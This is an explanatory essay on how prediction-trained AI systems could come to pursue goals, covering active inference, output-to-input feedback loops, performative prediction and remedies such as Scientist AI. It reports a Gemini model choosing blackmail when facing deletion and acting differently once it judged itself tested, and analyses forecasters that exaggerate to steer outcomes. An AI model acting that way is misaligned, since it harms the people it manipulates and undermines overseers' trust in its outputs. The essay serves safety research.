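In active inference, the brain runs a generative model, which can produce the signals it expects to receive. This is close to what janus means by a simulator. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a 2023 post that mostly presents Jan Kulveit's ideas, finds no deep conceptual difference between the two. The accounts differ on whether a system's outputs ever come back to it as inputs.

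### Two vocabularies for one machine

Most terms in one account have a counterpart in the other.

| Simulator view | Active inference |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Generative model |
| Next token in the training text | Sensory input |
| Loss on the training text | Prediction error |
| Pressure to learn how the processes behind the text work | Learning a model of the world |
| Continuing a text token by token | Imagining how events could unfold |

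On this translation, pretraining is a strange kind of perception. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare it to having no senses except the ability to overhear conversations, which switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. If you heard that a woman had drawn her sword and condemned the heretics, you couldn't tell whether this was medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game. They think language models present some false statements as fact because nothing ties the models to one time and place.

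The 2023 post lists three differences that remain after the translation. In the simulator view, the model doesn't act on the world, while active inference treats action as a second way to reduce prediction error. Active inference also assumes that a system learns all the time, whereas developers train a language model first and use it afterwards. The third difference is that people and animals have preference priors under active inference. Kulveit agrees in the AXRP interview that a model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent of these, though he thinks later training makes some of its beliefs fixed.

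### The missing return path

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already act on the world. People publish a model's text, carry out its plans, feed its output to other software and pick up its ideas. Some of these effects show up on the internet, in text that later models learn from. But the model lacks fast feedback from its actions. A person who raises an arm feels it move at once, while a model's words may come back as input only when its developer trains a successor, perhaps a year later.

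They foresee three ways of closing the loop, from loosest to tightest:

1. Developers train the next model on web text that includes the earlier model's output.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously, with each output and each user's response updating its weights.

A loop is tighter if the model's outputs come back as inputs sooner, if successive models share more of their weights, and if the model's own interactions make up more of the training data. Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt quickly and work independently.

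They predict two results. One is greater self-awareness, in the functional sense that the model has more information about itself and its situation. Suppose you could see the world only through dozens of security cameras and had to work out which person on screen was you. Knowing your hair colour would help, but waving a hand would settle it. Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, objected that you could instead look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit accepted this but thought such methods were slower and less reliable.

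His evidence from language models is that many trained by companies other than OpenAI called themselves ChatGPT. We would expect this if they had learned from web text how chatbots write and that chatbots are usually ChatGPT. It shows that a model can learn from reading what kind of author it is. But the models got their own names wrong, so they had recognised a type of text rather than their own text. If several models write alike, a model may never be able to tell its own text from theirs by reading alone. It would have better evidence if it wrote something unusual and later came across it again.

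The other predicted result is that the model's beliefs will change the world to match them. In the 2023 post's example, a model hits on a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model's training then reinforces the computation that produces it. According to the post, none of this requires the model to want anything or have intentions. *Predictive Minds* makes a stronger prediction, that minimising prediction error will by itself produce "a drive to modify the world".

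### When recycled text pulls on the world

Simple arithmetic shows how much of this follows from feeding outputs back. Suppose a model uses a certain explanation in 0.7 of its texts about the formula, while human writers use it in 0.3 of theirs. Each new training set is half the previous model's output and half human text, and each new model matches the frequencies it was trained on. The first successor uses the explanation at a rate of

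0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

and the next two at 0.4 and 0.35. A model trained only on the human text would have reached 0.3 immediately. If the old model's output made up 90% of each training set, the rates would be 0.66, 0.62 and 0.59. Recycling therefore slows learning, but it exerts no pull on the human writers, who stay at 0.3 throughout. In the extreme case, where a model learns only from its own text, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, point out that retraining just confirms its existing biases.

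The model can influence the world only if the world responds to its outputs. Suppose that before each training run, human writers move a quarter of the way from their own rate towards the current model's rate.

| Generation | Model, if writers don't respond | Model, if writers respond | Writers who respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
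| 3 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Eventually | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Now the model has moved the writers more than halfway from 0.3 to the midpoint between them. If it had started at 0.1, it would have moved them just as easily in the other direction, and both would have ended at 0.22. The model pulls the writers towards whatever it happened to predict, and nothing chooses an output for its effect at any stage.

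In the formula example, readers also select which outputs to repeat. Suppose a model gives two explanations equally often, readers repeat the first twice as often as the second, and the next model learns only from what readers repeat. Over three such rounds, the first explanation's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and then 8/9. The direction of this change comes from the readers' taste, as it does when a catchy tune spreads. Training doesn't reward the model for having started the trend, because a computation that predicts the explanation gets the same credit even if a schoolteacher thought of it first.

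So the forecast of a pull is right if people respond to what models write, and the post's caveat is also right. The stronger forecast, of a drive, requires something more, such as a training signal that credits an output for its later effects. Scoring a model's forecast against an outcome that the forecast changed may provide that signal, depending on the scoring rule.

### Does purpose have to come first?

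Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, start from the same theory but put more weight on the difference. An animal learns its model of the world while controlling the movements that keep it alive, so the model has to capture the effects of the animal's actions, and each action tests the model. They consider this engagement with the world essential to genuine understanding. The article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (2024), say that it gives organisms a "sense of mattering". They also suggest that future AI systems might learn by engaging with the world before, or instead of, passive training.

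*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compares living things with AI systems. The nematode *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and its nervous system seems to model the worm's own movements more than its surroundings. In a worm that couldn't move, recordings from 109 neurons still showed the activity patterns for going forward, reversing and turning. More complex animals have needs and goals "from the outset", supplied by the system that regulates the body. People acquire language later, building on a model of the world they already use. AI developers typically work in the opposite order, teaching a system language first and adding action afterwards.

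Kulveit and colleagues reply to *Generating meaning*, which was already circulating in 2023, by arguing that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop from outputs back to inputs tightens. They may be right about understanding. Pezzulo and his co-authors conceded in 2026 that it is unclear whether passive training will hit fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of things like space.

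The biologists have the better argument about goals. Tightening the loop between a language model's outputs and its inputs doesn't give it preferences, and without them it could learn to expect whatever happens, like the animal that got used to the dark room. But the comparison with animals doesn't rule out training a model passively first and giving it preferences later. Kulveit describes post-training as doing roughly this when it fixes the model's predictions of what a helpful assistant would say.

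### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

A system whose outputs return as inputs also has to keep track of which inputs it produced. Ortega and colleagues use a game to show what goes wrong if it doesn't. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. A predictor learns from records of the expert's games, which don't include what the expert was told.

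As a spectator, the predictor does well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert opens the left one, it can be sure the prize is there:

P(prize left | expert opens left) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Now the predictor plays the game itself by sampling what the expert would do, and it samples "left". If it treats this choice like any other event in the record, it again becomes certain that the prize is on the left, although the real chance is still 0.5. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew where the prize was, but the predictor chose at random. Ortega and colleagues call this false certainty a self-delusion, and their remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions. The system then ignores what its choice would have revealed if the expert had made it, and learns only from what happens next.

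Seeing the outcome doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fallible expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A copy of the expert starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. It should now give machine 3 about an 8% chance of being the best. But if it also counts its own choice as evidence, it raises that chance to 33%, so it is more confident in machine 3 after losing than it was before playing.

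Ortega and colleagues simulated three games of 20 rounds for each kind of player. Two of the three players that treated their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, and one of these played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds while winning only five times. All three players that treated their choices as interventions ended up playing mostly the best machine. The player stuck on machine 3 kept choosing it because it had chosen it before, regardless of what the choice achieved. In a closed loop like this, an outside observer could mistake persistence for pursuit of a goal.

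A language model faces the same problem whenever it reads back its own words. If it invents an expert's opinion in one sentence, it can treat that opinion as a fact in the next. Similarly, a suspicious line the model wrote itself made it more confident that the manager in the emails was a schemer. Treating its own words as evidence is a mistake in a report about the real world, though a small one when the prompt already contains most of what the expert knew. It is not a mistake in fiction, where writing that the prize is on the left puts it there. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that the right inference depends on whether the choice or the fact came first.

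Animals have a mechanism for recognizing the effects of their own actions. When the brain sends a signal to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which lets them discount the sensations the movement will cause. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model without such a mechanism to a person with delusions of control, who experiences their own movements as caused by someone else.

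Labelling the model's words isn't enough, because the model must also learn to use the labelled words differently. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model make its own choice during training, then scoring it on the probability it gave to what an expert would have done. But this method needs an expert who can respond to situations the model has created, which records of past experts can't do.

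### Goals as predictions about oneself

A system that separates its own actions from other events can also try to predict those actions, which suggests another way prediction could produce goals. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the system believes it. For example, a person who believes "I grab that glass of water" in the right way reaches for the glass. The post then defines a goal as a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" meets both conditions. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it will happen whatever the person does, and "I will freeze" is not one because, although it depends on the person's actions, it is unlikely.

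The definition doesn't mention rewards or preferences, which makes it attractive for systems that seem to lack them. But it leaves out some goals, as the post acknowledges. For example, most Olympic champions didn't think they were likely to win a medal when they started training. The post suggests that they had a bias towards believing they would win, strong enough that their other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjusted to it. That bias is a prediction that resists revision, so it is effectively a preference prior.

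The definition also counts outcomes that aren't goals. If you walk to work every day, you can predict that your shoes will wear out, and that outcome depends on your walking, but it isn't your goal. Blocking the outcome shows the difference. Someone given indestructible shoes won't look for another way to wear them out, whereas someone whose glass is empty will go to the tap.

The post applies its account to tests that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised that a test was artificial, and in about 25% of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to misbehave if it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation, and tended to behave well if it suspected a trap. In one test, it noted that an AI facing deletion had been given material for blackmail, called the prompt "a clear AI safety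 sandbox", and concluded that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post takes this as evidence that Gemini has no stable preference about being deleted or about blackmail, and instead works out what kind of scenario it is in and writes what would make that scenario coherent.

That reading fits the results, but so do others. A model with stable preferences about real people could play along once it decided that nobody was at risk, just as a person who would never commit a murder may do so in a video game. A model that had learned to give graders what they seem to expect might also blackmail when the scenario looks like a puzzle and behave well when it looks like a trap. The tests also cannot show what prediction alone produced, because Gemini has been through post-training.

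In the most complete mathematical treatment of self-prediction, an agent's goal comes from a separate reward, and self-prediction changes how the agent pursues it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. The agent considers many hypotheses about the universe, each covering both itself and its surroundings, and updates them after every action and observation. It then chooses the action that leads it to expect the most reward.

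One change is that the agent can plan beyond the steps it calculates. If it calculates only one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, it will come to predict that it will keep choosing well, and it will make its next choice with those later choices in mind. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such an agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead. If it has a goal, it can therefore come to pursue that goal over the long term.

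Their agent also counts its own choice as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warn against. Suppose it must cooperate with or defect against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets none. Game theorists usually recommend defecting, since that scores higher whatever the other player does. But the copy runs the same program, so the agent expects it to make the same choice, and therefore expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. With these scores, the agent favors cooperating whenever it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 75%.

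The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The copy's choice is correlated with the agent's because the same program produces both, but the predictor's choice of box has no such link with the prize, and the delusion is believing that it does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agent's predictions approach the truth as it gains experience, as long as the true universe is among its hypotheses. If such an agent played the box game repeatedly, it would find frogs half the time and stop trusting its own choices.

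But experience can't correct a belief that the agent never tests. An agent may believe that departing from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a universe with little reward, so it never departs from them and never learns whether the belief is true. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind can make any fixed way of behaving look like the best one. Self-prediction can thus entrench behaviour simply because the system expects it of itself, even when a reward favours different behaviour.

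### How far the loop has closed

Filan suggested to Kulveit that language models already have a closed loop, because each token they produce becomes part of their next input. Kulveit largely agreed, but compared this to having short-term memory that never gets stored. The model's deeper knowledge of cause and effect comes from pretraining, which is much larger and has no such loop.

Tools make the loop within a task much more informative. When an agent runs a program it has written and reads the error message, it gets information from the computer that its own words couldn't provide. If it then tries a different fix, its output depends on what its last output achieved. GPT-OSS-20B got this kind of feedback in the grid, where each move changed the position it saw next. Such an agent can meet the test of steering around obstacles for as long as the task lasts, usually towards an outcome the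 prompt specifies.

An agent's saved notes can carry the effects of one task, including any mistakes, into the next without changing the model's weights. If the agent records a guess and later reads it as an established fact, it makes the same error as the predictor with the boxes, but with days instead of seconds between the choice and the false inference.

Continual training would close the loop across tasks more thoroughly, because the consequences of one task would change the weights the model uses in the next. Meulemans and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that getting anything like their agent's foresight from continual training of neural networks remained a major open problem. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still listed continual learning among the unsolved challenges for AI systems that act in the physical world. The tightest of the three loops in *Predictive Minds* was therefore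 still mostly unrealized, while the loosest requires only that developers keep collecting text from a web that models help to write.

Reinforcement learning already creates a feedback loop in which a model's outputs lead to changes in its weights. Kulveit and colleagues count this as only a minimal version of the loop, because the model acts in training rather than among its users. Reinforcement learning also uses a grader's score, so any goals that emerge can't be attributed to prediction error alone.

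## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

A forecast can affect events as soon as people read it, before any later model trains on the results. If a navigation app tells thousands of drivers leaving a concert that a country road is the quickest way home, the road fills up and the forecast turns out wrong. If a trusted forecaster says that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such cases, which are called performative prediction. A forecaster in these cases can score well by foreseeing the outcome or by influencing it.

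### The bank run

A scoring rule converts a forecast and the actual outcome into a score. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximize its expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. One example is the logarithmic score, which is a language model's loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a lower loss. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of a run (a rush of customers to withdraw their money) regardless of what anyone says about it. A forecaster that announces 90% has an average loss of 0.325, and one that exaggerates to 97.3% has an average loss of 0.386.

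This reasoning fails if the announcement changes the chance of a run. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts bank runs, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

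A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after the newspaper publishes it, so that f(p) = p. This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. Publishing any other forecast makes it at least slightly wrong. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the true chance becomes 47.6%, and if it publishes 70%, the true chance becomes 71.8%.

Suppose the AI knows how readers will react and chooses the announcement with the lowest expected loss. That expected loss is the outcome's entropy (the loss from uncertainty) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and announced probabilities (the loss from inaccuracy).

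| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.293 | 0.008 | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.234 | 0.018 | 0.252 |

The AI minimizes its loss by announcing 97.3%, even though it correctly predicts that the true chance will then be only 93.7%. The best forecast near the calm end is 5.5%, which has a higher loss. The AI therefore does best by exaggerating in the direction that starts a panic.

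The AI prefers a bank run because of how these particular readers react, not because the scoring rule favours runs. No announcement can bring the chance of a run below 8.1%, but one can raise it as high as 94.6%, so the AI can make a run more predictable than calm. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the figures would be reversed. The best announcement would then be 2.7%, and the AI would be helping to keep the bank open. The AI steers towards predictability, and the fate of the bank is only a means to that. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that, in the extreme case, a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

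So a system scored only on accuracy can come to prefer some outcomes over others, but only if something selects its forecasts for their effects. In this case, the AI made that selection itself by comparing the effects each announcement would have.

### Why the best forecast is almost never honest

Announcing 90% would be accurate and would also make a run likely, but the AI gets a lower loss by announcing slightly more. Moving the announcement from 90% to 91% raises the true chance to 90.6%. The forecast is now slightly wrong, which adds less than 0.0001 to the loss, but the outcome is more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.014. Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the loss because a proper scoring rule is flat around the honest answer. The gain from making the outcome more predictable is not flat there, so it outweighs the added error.

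The same argument applies to nearly any fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues consider reports strictly between 0% and 100%. They prove that if the scoring rule is strictly proper and smooth, and the world's response to forecasts is a smooth function drawn at random from a wide range, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a fixed point at exactly 50% under the log score, where a small change in the true chance makes the outcome no more predictable. The problem can arise even when forecasts don't have a powerful influence. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the world dampens the effect of a forecast, there is only one fixed point, and the forecaster still does better by reporting something else.

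Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Under the quadratic score, another strictly proper rule, the bank-run AI would score best by predicting a run with certainty. If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that keeps the highest-scoring report as close to accurate as they like. But the penalties under such a rule are exponentially larger for some probabilities than for others, so an AI trained with it might be much worse at predicting probabilities near 50% than near 67%. The AI would still prefer some fixed points to others. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports.

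### Refitting to the results

Suppose the newspaper's developers instead record how often runs occur after the AI's forecasts, refit the AI to match that frequency, and repeat. Each new forecast is then f of the previous one. An AI that starts at 50% moves to 48%, 45%, 41% and 37%, and eventually settles at 10%. One that starts at 70% moves to 72%, 74% and 76%, and eventually settles at 90%. Refitting even removes the exaggeration from an AI that starts at 97.3%, which moves to 93.7%, then 92.2%, and finally 90%.

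The process settles at 60% only if it starts there. Each round multiplies a forecast's small distance from a fixed point by the slope of f at that point. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so forecasts near those points move closer to them. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so a forecast that is one point away is about 1.2 points away in the next round.

The refitted AI has no preference between calm and panic, and only its starting point determines which it ends up forecasting. It can still do harm, because an AI that starts at 70% helps to bring about a 90% chance of a run, even though no step in the process selects for that result.

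Ordinary supervised training works like refitting. Gradient descent takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it, without calculating how another forecast would have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of training also leads to fixed points, as long as outcomes don't respond too strongly to forecasts. So training doesn't reward steering merely because forecasts affect outcomes. Reinforcement learning would reward steering if it treated the announcement as an action and the score as its reward. For example, it would reinforce an announcement of 97.3% for causing the panic that made it nearly right.

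Not all researchers regard steering as a fault. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the target of refitting a "performatively stable" model, meaning the best model for the data it produces. A "performatively optimal" model has the lowest loss after accounting for its effect on the data. They describe the optimal model as typically more desirable because its loss is lower, though it is harder to find. A developer who chose the optimal model for the bank would build in the preference for panic. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer fixed points because people can rely on them when making decisions.

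### When training selects for effects by accident

Developers may also reward steering without meaning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods reward it. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes all the error on the first number in the next.

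Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop of meta-learning, a second process that adjusts how the learners learn. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and a program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often came to predict more than 0.5. A learner that had done so by chance had an easier next round, so the program was more likely to copy it.

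In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a point. The training rewarded only the current round, so the learner should always have defected. Again, a simple method passed the test, and adding an outer loop often led to cooperation. But Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move, failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, with the learner cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperation came after cooperation and most of its defection came after defection, which made the two moves look about equally good.

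Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose software predicts what readers will click. In the simulation, showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. Some drift would have occurred under any training method, so the result shows only that population-based training increased it. The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier effects on it. This largely worked in the two small tests but failed on the news site.

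These learners were tiny, and two of the three environments were built only to provide the incentive. But outer loops are common outside the laboratory, and Hudson counts economic competition as one. Suppose several newspapers run forecasting AIs, and readers gradually move to the one with the best record. The AI that forecasts 97.3% will have a better record than the one that honestly forecasts 90%, so readers will select for exaggeration without knowing it.

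One of the three researchers later proposed running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The test was designed for training methods, though, and it isn't obvious how to tell a finished model what to maximise. A prompt could explain the game, but the result might depend on the wording. Fine-tuning the model with rewards for the current round alone would be more direct, and cooperation after that would be more worrying. Even then, the model might cooperate only because it was writing a far-sighted character, so researchers would need situations unlike anything in its training text, perhaps described in an invented language. The model's training text might also include descriptions of the test.

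### What a model learns from data it could not influence

Pretraining on fixed text doesn't select a model for the effects of its predictions, but people may later use the model to make forecasts that do have effects. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that if we know only that a model learned to predict, we can't tell how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. It might be a predictive model of the world, an agent trying to minimise its loss, or an agent trying to maximise its long-run accuracy, and all three could do equally well on the training text. For most of their analysis, they assume a model that makes each prediction as good as it can, without adjusting early outputs to improve later ones.

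Even under that assumption, the model's forecast for the bank run is undetermined, because "the best prediction" could mean two things. A model might have learned to announce the probability that matches its picture of the world, or the one that will have the lowest loss. The two rules always give the same answer on records of past bank runs. When readers are waiting for the forecast, a model following the first rule looks for a fixed point, a probability that is still accurate after readers react to it, while a model following the second announces 97.3%.

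Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained on historical data may never learn to consider the effects of its forecasts. Hudson lists the opposite possibility, that a model trained only on historical data starts to exploit those effects once it has evidence of them. The training data fits both possibilities. The first seems more likely, because exploiting the effects would require comparing possible announcements by their consequences, which pretraining never rewarded. But this is a guess about how networks generalise. Hubinger and colleagues are fairly hopeful that models will learn only to predict, because prediction is a simple objective, but minimising loss is a simple objective too.

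### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an AI that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the AI gets a perfect score. The paper discusses a remedy from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for how accurate its answer would be if nobody read it. Developers could approximate this by withholding a random tenth of the forecasts and scoring only those, so that the AI would gain nothing from influencing readers.

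The main drawback is that the AI predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Suppose the bank would have a 30% chance of a run if no forecast appeared. The AI would learn to say 30%, but whenever the newspaper printed that figure, the true chance would be 24.6%. For some purposes, people want the unread forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate, so that schools can help them. The useful figure is a student's chance of graduating without help. But to score such forecasts, a district would have to ignore some of them and leave those students without the extra help. It would also learn nothing from the forecasts it acted on.

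### Making forecasters compete

Under Hudson's remedy, people choosing between actions ask for a separate forecast of what will happen under each one, so that the forecast can't change the outcome by changing the choice. With a single forecaster, this creates another incentive to give false forecasts. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed, and it has a 50% chance of success under plan A and 25% under plan B. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the manager chooses plan A, and the forecaster's average loss is 0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for plan A, the manager chooses plan B, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster's average loss falls to 0.56.

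Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than its rivals. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable plan, because that plan is easier for its rivals to predict too. The manager also believes the more favourable of the forecasts for each plan. If one forecaster says 20% for plan A and the other honestly says 50%, the manager chooses plan A, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report, the manager chooses the best plan and all the forecasts for that plan are honest. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to steer even when the environment rewarded it. The method also removed steering that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than just taking away the incentive.

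The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and it doesn't rule out some dishonesty about the plans the manager rejects. It also covers only influence that passes through the manager's decision. A newspaper, for example, can't list everything that thousands of readers might do and ask for a forecast under each possibility. Using copies of one model as the competitors could also weaken the incentive. If each copy expects the other to give the same answer, it expects a score of zero whether or not that answer is true.

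### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have a more ambitious proposal, a predictor with no stake in what happens, which they call Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and acknowledged that even an AI with no aim except accuracy might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. They suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. This approach has the same drawback as the counterfactual oracle.

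In the latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead separate predicting from deciding what to announce. The predictor treats the announcement as an event in the world and estimates what would follow from each possible one. For the bank, this amounts to learning the function f. Ordinary code, which people can inspect, then looks for announcements that would still be correct after publication and chooses between them by a written rule. If there are none, it looks for one that is as close to correct as possible. A rule that favoured financial stability would choose 10% over 90%. Someone still has to prefer one outcome to the other, but the preference is now in a rule that people can read and change.

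The training has to be what they call consequence-invariant, meaning that the predictor learns from a fixed set of data and no part of the process favours a version of it because of what its answers bring about. This rules out the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, including choosing between saved versions of a model by how well they perform after release. A later training run is a kind of refitting if its data include the results of published forecasts.

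The design also records statements in the predictor's data as facts about who said what and when. If a company states that its product is safe, the data records that the company said so on a certain date. The predictor separately estimates whether the product is safe by weighing all the evidence. This is meant to let the predictor explain people's goals and lies without picking them up by imitation.

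The 2026 paper includes a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail that blocks answers with a high predicted risk:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar losses, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. They don't measure either number. A critic who suspects that training might produce a goal-directed predictor by accident can accept the bound but expect C to be large.

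In July 2026, the design was still a set of requirements and lacked a finished algorithm for converting ordinary text into the form it needs. The predictor is also not supposed to start from an existing language model, so developers couldn't reuse the pretraining they have already paid for. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

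## Planning and optimisation learned inside a predictor

A predictor might learn to plan even if its training never rewards it for its effects on the world, because planning helps it predict people who plan. Learning to plan in this way is different from having a goal of its own. A more worrying possibility is an instrumental predictor, a model that has an unrelated aim and predicts well only because doing so serves that aim. Experiments show that predictors can learn goal-directed procedures, but the case for instrumental predictors is still mostly theoretical.

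### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the resulting network also searches in this way, for example by comparing plans, it is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the loss when two aims coincide in training, as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner did for the maze-solving network.

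The definition concerns how a system works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer, not the cap, who searched for a way to do so. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a learned optimiser is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, rather than a small agent inside it.

A learned optimiser need not have a goal about the world. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a 2023 paper, proposes that next-token training leads a transformer to run something like gradient descent as it processes text. The network fits a small temporary model to the text so far and uses it to predict what comes next. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, such a process would adjust the temporary model until it predicted 8. Its objective is to fit the passage, so it would have no goal of making 8s more common in the world.

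### Learning by trial and error from recordings

A predictor can also learn to pursue rewards that it has never received. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed this with tasks such as Dark Room, where an agent must find an invisible goal on a 9 by 9 grid. The agent observes only its own position, gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal, and returns to the centre after 20 steps. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many versions of the task, each with the goal in a different place, and saved its whole history on each version, from aimless wandering to competent play.

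They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. The loss was the same as a language model's, with actions in place of tokens. The transformer received no reward for reaching the goal, and its predictions had no effect on the recordings.

Finally, the researchers froze the transformer's weights and had it choose actions in new tasks, with its own attempts now serving as its context. It explored, found the goal and returned to it more and more reliably. In the recordings, an agent that stumbled on the goal tended to go back there. To predict this, the transformer had to work out from earlier attempts where the reward had appeared and expect the agent to do slightly better next time, so it improved when it acted on its own predictions.

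The training recordings had to show learning. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore, and when the researchers started it with a mediocre player's record in Dark Room, it kept playing at about that level. Starting from the same record, the transformer trained on whole learning histories improved until it played nearly perfectly. It also needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts.

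In a harder task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations, but it did almost perfectly. In another test, it played ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines had usually been better in training, and the researchers reversed this for the test, but the transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out that a network could not do this by memorising its training tasks.

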